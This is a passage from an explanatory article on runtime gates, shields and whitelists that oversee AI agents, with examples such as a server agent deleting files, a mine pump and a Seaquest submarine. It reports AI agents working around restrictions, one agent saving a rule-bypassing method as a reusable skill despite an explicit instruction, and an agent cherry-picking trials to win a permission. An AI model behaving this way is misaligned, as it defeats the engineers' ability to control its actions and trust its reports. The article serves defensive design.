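With the detailed instructions, average safety rose by 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gained an average of 0.64 points in safety, more than the models with downloadable weights, though some also lost more helpfulness.

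Plaut concedes that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful, and that it used only one benchmark. The instruction also works only if the model follows it, so it can only supplement a gate. Quitting isn't always safe, either. An agent that stops a service and quits before restarting it leaves the server worse off than if it had done nothing.

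### Whether the person can answer

The engineer's answer is useful only if it arrives in time. In Arizona, even an instructor who saw the danger and called out immediately could not have saved the jet. If the agent sends its message when the disk reaches 80 GB, the engineer has at least two and a half hours to reply before the disk can reach 92.5 GB, when the gate has to start the script. If the agent waits until 90 GB, the engineer may have only half an hour, possibly at night. The agent should therefore ask early, and the gate should start the script on schedule if nobody has replied. Plaut similarly recommends combining requests for help with cautious action until help arrives, because people may respond too slowly to check every action.

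Frequent approval requests also weaken the safeguard. Suppose an agent sends the engineer 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do harm. An engineer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time and approves a harmful request about once every five working days. Careful reading rarely changes the decision, so people have little reason to keep doing it. The result is approval fatigue, in which people still approve each request but no longer judge whether it is safe.

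How much this matters depends on what the gate passes to the person. In tests of Trident, for example, automatic approval let through a larger share of attacks when the user had let an email determine the action.

A stricter gate can make fatigue worse. The small judge model that Ray tested refused 78 of every 100 tool calls, and a person would have to answer that many questions if each refusal became one. The gate with a larger judge refused only 12% of calls, but it reduced the number of successful attacks in 949 runs from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers can reduce the number of questions by having the system handle routine refusals automatically and ask a person only when the answer could change the outcome. For example, the system can refuse an agent's request to delete the backups without asking anyone, because the answer is always no, but a person needs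 to decide what to do when customers' files are filling a disk.

### What the agent tries after a refusal

A refusal doesn't end the task unless engineers have designed the system to stop there. The agent may try another action instead. This probably helped in the customer-service experiments with NOMOS and FORGE, but it is dangerous when an attacker has redirected the agent or when the next action is worse than the first.

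A recording of the agent working without a gate can't show which of these will happen, since it contains no refusals. In Ray's paired runs with the larger judge, the number of successful attacks fell by only 7, although the outcome changed in 51 tasks. Some attacks succeeded only with the gate. The gate must have caused those successes if the agent always responds the same way to the same input, but if its responses vary, some of those attacks might have succeeded anyway.

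Ray also worked out how a gate should allow for the agent's reaction. Let p be the probability that a proposal breaks the policy, λ the weight given to harm, and w the cost of refusing a legitimate action. Let Γ be how much higher the expected future cost is after a refusal than after permission. The best gate in his model refuses if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

An ordinary threshold sets Γ to zero. Suppose λ is 10, w is 1 and p is 20%. The left side is then 1.2, so the gate should refuse if nothing else depends on the decision. But if a refusal would lead the agent to try something more dangerous, making Γ 1.5, the gate should permit the action.

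Few engineers would want to permit a suspicious action for that reason. They can end the task instead, which prevents the agent from trying again but also from correcting a genuine mistake. A compromise is to allow a correction after the first refusal and end the task after the second, which requires the gate to keep a record of what it has refused.

In a small theoretical model that Ray solved exactly, where the agent may retry once, memory greatly reduced the cost. With the chance of harm limited to 5%, the cost was 0.55 for a gate that used the full history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold. The model is artificial, so these figures don't predict the size of the reduction for a real agent.

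Real agents look for other routes. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Ray recommends that anyone who publishes tests of a gate say whether the agent can tell that the gate has refused it, and run the same tasks with the gate on and off.

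## Noticing that conditions have changed and revising the list

The agent deleted customers' signed contracts because the gate checked each file's folder and age, but not whether programs still used the folder only for temporary files. A system can test such assumptions while it runs, but engineers have to decide what happens when a test fails and who may change the list.

### Deriving the checks from a proof

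*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for working out what to check. The method starts with a proof that a system is safe in a model of its environment. A theorem prover then turns the model into formulas that a computer can evaluate using sensor readings. The proof applies to the real system as long as the readings satisfy the formulas, and a fallback action takes over when they don't.

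Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the net flow into the tank, and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The controller must never choose a flow that could overfill the tank before its next decision, so

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The model also predicts the level after t seconds:

new level = x + f × t

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller sets the inflow at least every 10 seconds. At 95 litres, it may let in at most 0.5 litres a second. If it lets in 0.4, the level should be 99 litres after 10 seconds. A reading of 99.5 means something missing from the model is adding water, and the fallback can close the inlet before the tank overflows.

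ModelPlex produces three kinds of check. The first tests the controller's choice before it takes effect, as an ordinary gate does. The second compares successive readings with the model, allowing for small effects that the model ignores. The third tests whether a choice would still be safe if the world departed from the model by up to a stated amount. For example, if an unknown source might add 0.1 litres a second, the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.4 litres a second when the level is 95 litres.

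*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts ModelPlex with the Simplex architecture. Simplex concentrates on whether the controller's actions are safe, while ModelPlex also checks that the surroundings behave as the model predicts.

Mitsch and Platzer derive the formulas automatically because people easily get them wrong. For example, their model resets a stopwatch to zero after each decision. Someone writing the check by hand might require the stopwatch to read zero, even though it has been running since the decision.

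### What the checks miss

The comparison with the model comes after the action, so if the unknown source adds 0.3 litres a second, the level reaches 102 litres before the next reading. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that the system could recover if the fallback stepped in as soon as such a departure from the model began, but a sensor can show only the departure's effects. The look-ahead check would prevent the overflow only if the engineers had allowed for a source that large. Mitsch and Platzer say no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far the world can differ from the model. The fallback needs that limit too, because its safety proof uses the same model.

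The checks can also miss a brief problem between two readings, such as the level rising above the maximum and falling again. They also cover only what the sensors measure, which in the tank means the level, the flow and the time. Every check would pass if somebody filled the tank with the wrong liquid.

For the scratch folder, the engineers need a measurable proxy for "every program uses this folder only for temporary files". They could list the accounts that may write there and have the gate check the owner of every file once a day and again just before each deletion. The check would fail within a day of the other team's program saving its first contract, almost a week before the agent could delete that contract. The gate would then suspend the deletion entry and message the engineer.

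Checking file owners works only if the program has its own account. If it shares one with an approved program, its files will appear to have an approved owner. The gate could also check for programs that open files more than seven days old, but the agent may delete some old contracts before anyone opens one. As a last resort, the gate could suspend deletions when a program reports a missing file, which would limit the loss but not prevent it.

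The engineers can limit the damage from noticing a change late by having the agent move old files to another disk for 30 days before anything deletes them. Moving them elsewhere on the same disk would free no space. Once the engineers suspend deletions, they also need to start the fallback earlier, because clearing the scratch folder may be the agent's only way to stop the disk from filling.

### The mine pump

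A system can also try to repair its own rules when an assumption fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated mine with two requirements. If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step. If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step, because running it could set off an explosion. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

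Between 0 and 2 units of water flow in at each step, and the pump removes 6. The water counts as high from 10 units and can't rise above 18. Electricity sometimes costs four times its lower price, so a learning agent can save money by pumping early, when power is cheap. During training, Georgescu and colleagues enforced the assumption that high water and methane don't coincide, but the two could coincide in the deployment tests.

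The self-repairing shield then works as follows:

1. A checker compares each new state with the assumptions. When high water and methane appear together, it pauses the agent.
2. The repair software weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two never coincide.
3. Another program checks whether any controller could still meet both requirements. None can, because the rules now sometimes require the pump to be on and off at once.
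4. The repair software weakens a requirement. The pump now has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.
5. The system computes a new shield from the revised rules, and the agent continues.

The main comparison is with a static shield that enforces both requirements where possible. When no action satisfies both, the shield allows any action. The table shows how often each system followed the rules.

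| System | Compliance in training | Compliance in deployment | Average reward in deployment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller with the original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with the static shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

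Two other learning methods trained agents to respect the rules without blocking any actions, and their compliance also fell from 100% in training to about 1% in deployment. Good behaviour while the assumption held was therefore no evidence of how any of these systems would behave once it failed. The fixed controller with the repaired rules shows that the rules wouldn't have needed repair at run time if somebody had foreseen the problem, though the learning agent earned a better reward.

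The rules have to hold throughout a run and a single lapse breaks them, so a system can score zero in the table without breaking them at every step. Georgescu and colleagues measured compliance against the repaired rules. The self-repairing shield would have failed under the original rules too, because it left the pump off when there was both high water and methane. No system could have met the original rules in those conditions.

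The repair begins only after the checker observes the failure, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be slow when there are many rules. A simulation can be paused while the software computes new rules, but a real mine keeps filling during the delay.

Some assumptions can't trigger a repair because no finite record can prove them false. In an extended version, the shield must also ensure that high water always goes down eventually. This is impossible if methane stays forever, so Georgescu and colleagues added an assumption that methane eventually clears for at least two steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear later, so the checker can only warn that the wait has become unusually long.

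### Running out of oxygen in Seaquest

The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original shield assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the tests, the submarine used two units per step once its supply fell from 64 units to 48.

The submarine rises 4 units per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the greatest depth, 92. Under the old assumption that it uses 1 unit of oxygen per step, it could stay there until it had just over 23 units left. At the faster rate of 2 units per step, it needs more than 46, so a submarine that waits until the old limit runs out of oxygen about halfway up.

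All the shields kept the submarine supplied with oxygen throughout training. In the tests, the static shield's success rate fell to zero. The self-repairing shield again succeeded every time, as did a shield that had the right oxygen rules from the beginning.

The repair changed the assumption about oxygen and dropped two of the rescue goals, which the submarine could no longer guarantee to meet safely. Georgescu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the oxygen never ran out, so abandoning those divers didn't lower the success rate.

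### Who approves a weaker requirement

In both experiments, the software changed an assumption about the world and then weakened a requirement that people had set. Weakening an assumption makes the shield more cautious, because it must account for more possibilities. In Seaquest, for example, the repaired shield treats fewer combinations of depth and oxygen as safe. Weakening a requirement lets the system do something that people had ruled out.

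Dropping the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict in the mine. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the repair weakened the pumping rule on the assumption that running the pump in methane is highly dangerous. This choice is sensible, but logic alone doesn't determine it. Methane lasts four steps on average in the simulation, long enough at the highest inflow for the water to rise from the alarm level of 10 to the maximum of 18. High water only lowers the agent's reward in the simulation, but in a real mine it could drown people.

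The system repairs its rules automatically. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new requirements are achievable under the new assumptions, but their proof can't show that the people who set the old requirements would accept the new ones. The system keeps a readable record of what it changed, which helps anyone who later reviews the decision.

People can decide in advance which requirement to relax when there is no time to consult them. The mine's owners could rank the methane rule above the pumping rule and allow the software to weaken only the pumping rule. On the server, engineers could let the gate suspend permissions automatically but require a person's approval before it adds or widens one. Suspending a permission can also do harm if it removes the only action that would have prevented a failure, so the ranking has to cover those cases too.

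### Learning numbers within a fixed model

Two other designs keep the form of the rules and revise only the numbers in them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a shield safe for a range of values, then narrow the range as measurements arrive. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its exact braking strength is unknown. The shield calculates the train's stopping distance as for the car heading for a wall, using only the guaranteed braking rate.

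At 30 metres per second and a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements show that it will brake at 0.9 or more, it needs at most 500 metres and can start braking 400 metres later. The actual rule also allows for the distance the train covers before the next decision.

Every estimate from noisy measurements has some chance of being wrong. The engineers therefore set a limit on the total chance of error across all updates, such as one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. When too little remains for another update, the shield keeps its old estimate.

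The agent may help choose which measurements to use, but not after looking at their values. Otherwise it could justify going faster by measuring the brakes ten times and keeping only the best result. Feng and colleagues also forbid using the same measurement in more than one round of decisions, because earlier results may have influenced what the agent did next.

In this example, new information can only make the shield more permissive. That is correct if the unknown braking rate is constant, but if ice forms on the rails, the shield keeps the value it learned on dry ones. Another of their examples allows for change in the slope of the track, which varies by no more than a known amount per metre, so the shield relies less on an old measurement as the train moves away from where it was taken. In both cases, the form of the model stays fixed. If the brakes faded with heat and the model had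 no term for temperature, more measurements wouldn't add one.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a list of the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. The system estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and regularly recomputes the shield.

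Suppose the estimated risk that an action leads to an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, even though it would be acceptable if the true risk were 12%. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action, even though it would be unacceptable if the true risk were 28%. More data can narrow the range enough for the shields to agree. Both would permit the action at 10% to 16% and block it at 23% to 29%.

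The cautious shield may never get those data, because the agent can't learn about an action it isn't allowed to take. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps during training and choose at random from all its actions. This does little harm in a simulator, but on the company's server it would mean occasionally running commands that nobody had approved. The engineers would therefore have to gather such data on a disposable copy.

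The results varied between tasks. In one where the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99.2% of runs without a shield and 3.9% with the cautious shield. The shield didn't help in a task about avoiding another aircraft, where 8.3% of runs were unsafe with it and 7.3% without it. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the shield kept the agent on the first fairly safe route it found, even if a better one existed.

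In a third task, one of two roads carried a small risk at each of 100 steps. A shield that checked 75 steps ahead still allowed that road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a shield that checked 100 steps ahead, no runs were unsafe.

This method learns about an environment that is unknown but doesn't change. Suppose an action fails in 1% of its first 10,000 uses, and then a change makes it fail half the time. After another 100 uses, an estimate that counts every use equally has risen only to 1.5%. Engineers could give recent results more weight, but the estimates would rest on less data, so their ranges would be wider.

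*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier shield, designed for changing conditions, that can overrule a traffic-light controller. It keeps updating its estimates of how many cars will arrive from each direction, and a new shield replaces the old one at regular intervals. This helps when a motorway accident sends cars through the city. A slightly outdated shield there makes drivers wait longer, but for an agent that deletes files, the same delay could destroy irreplaceable data.

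### Trial runs and reviews

People have to revise most whitelists by hand. They can first try a new version in audit mode, which logs unlisted actions without blocking them. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend using this mode to test how whitelisting software handles updates, since a product may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security fixes. They also advise enforcing the list on a few machines first, then extending it gradually.

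A two-week trial on the company's server would show which everyday actions the new list would block, but it might miss a job that runs only at the end of the month. The trial also lets every unlisted action go ahead, including harmful ones. Many products therefore allow a mixture, such as logging changes to settings while blocking changes to the operating system's files.

Engineers shouldn't add everything in the log to the list, because they could approve something an attacker did during the trial. Sedgewick and colleagues similarly warn about building a list by scanning a machine that people have already used, because it may contain malicious software.

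Once the list is in force, each entry needs a record of what it depends on, such as a script, a service or a folder. When one of these changes, the gate can suspend the entry until someone reviews it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes such a rule for individual approvals. Each approval applies only to particular versions of the agent's context, rules, software, input and output, and lapses if any of them changes before the action happens. If no reviewer is available, the system waits or stops.

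Zabolotnii tested the proposal on 18 invented sequences of events. The full version made the intended decision in all 18, while a version that kept old approvals after the context or rules had changed made the intended decision in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the correct answers, so the test shows what the rule adds but not how often a real system would need it.

Another of Zabolotnii's experiments shows the weakness of revising a gate only after it makes mistakes. The gate checks the files that a coding agent wants to change. It initially let through 7 of 87 test cases that it should have stopped, and none after repairs. An AI model that hadn't seen the gate then wrote new cases from the stated policy. The gate let through 16 (26%) of the 62 new cases that its checks should have covered. Zabolotnii points out that changing how a gate combines its checks can't make up for a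 missing check.

### Permissions that expire

Reviews triggered by a change work only if somebody notices the change. The other team never touched the deletion entry or the programs it depended on, so it had no obvious reason to tell the engineers about the contracts. If the entry has an expiry date, somebody has to check whether the folder is still used as before when that date arrives.

If an assumption fails at a random moment and nobody notices until the next renewal, the entry stays wrong for half the renewal period on average, or 45 days if entries are renewed every 90 days. On that schedule, a company with 300 entries that spends 20 minutes on each renewal would need about 400 hours a year. Renewing twice as often would halve the delay but double the work, and hurried reviewers might approve entries without checking them. Engineers can save effort by renewing destructive permissions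 often and harmless ones, such as permission to read the logs, rarely.

Expiry can also remove a permission just when the agent needs it. If "restart a service" expires on a Friday evening, a failure that night may last until Monday. The gate should warn the engineers well before a permission expires. Removing entries that the agent hasn't used for a while is sensible for ordinary actions, but not for emergency actions, which may go unused for years.

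How much upkeep a whitelist needs depends largely on how often the work changes, which is one reason Sedgewick and colleagues prefer whitelists for machines with stable workloads. They say that keeping a whitelist current may be too difficult on phones, where applications change constantly. Industrial control systems run only a few programs and can be easier to cover, although a mistaken refusal there could stop a plant.

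Sedgewick and colleagues expect most updates to be automatic but want trained staff who can quickly correct a mistaken refusal or add a new threat. The organisation has to pay those staff every year it uses the list. Sedgewick and colleagues argue that a list that needs more upkeep may still cost less overall if it prevents more incidents.

### How many organisations keep up

Australia's government publishes unusually detailed figures on this. Each year the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, asks federal bodies about eight basic protections, including application control (another name for application whitelisting). ASD grades each protection from 0 to 3, and many of these bodies must reach Level 2 on all eight.

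ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 94% of entities took part, and that 22% of all entities reached Level 2 or higher on every control assessed, up from 15% in 2024 but below the 25% of 2023. An entity's overall level is its lowest level on any control, so these figures don't measure application control alone.

At least 46% of the bodies reached Level 2 on each of the eight protections except multi-factor authentication, for which IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* gives 34%. The highest figure it gives is 81%, for restrictions on Microsoft Office macros. The figure for application control is therefore between 46% and 81%. It is probably towards the lower end, since Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* lists application control among the three protections where agencies lag most.

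Application control is also one of three protections on which fewer bodies reached Level 2 than in 2023. ASD attributes the drop to stricter requirements it introduced in November 2023. To reach Level 2, a body now has to review its rules every year and block the programs on Microsoft's recommended blocklist. Some bodies that had previously qualified were doing neither. The figures don't show how many failed because of the annual review, but they suggest that setting up a whitelist is easier than maintaining it.

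The second requirement adds a denylist to the whitelist. ASD introduced it partly because attackers increasingly use legitimate programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. A whitelist that allows everything supplied with the operating system also allows those programs.

### Additions that the agent proposes

A team that can't keep up may want the agent to maintain its own list. The agent has useful information because it encounters every refusal that interrupts its work. On the server, it might notice that it could free space by compressing old logs, which the engineers forgot to allow. But if it could also approve the new entry, the whitelist would no longer restrict it. Zabolotnii therefore forbids any learned component from authorising a consequential action or changing the limits on its own authority.

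Zabolotnii describes a reported incident with an agent that could save new skills and reuse them in later tasks without review. The agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the method as a skill, and later rounds of automatic improvement made that skill more effective.

Engineers can let the agent propose an entry and have a person decide whether to add it. That person should see the exact rule as well as the agent's description of it, because a rule described as "compress old logs" might cover every file on the disk. Engineers can also run the rule against records of past activity to see what else it would have allowed.

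The people revising the list should choose the tests themselves so that an agent can't pick only the favorable ones. Feng and colleagues stop an agent from selecting measurements by their results for the same reason. For example, an agent requesting permission to compress files could run 50 trials on idle logs and leave out the one log that a program was still writing to.
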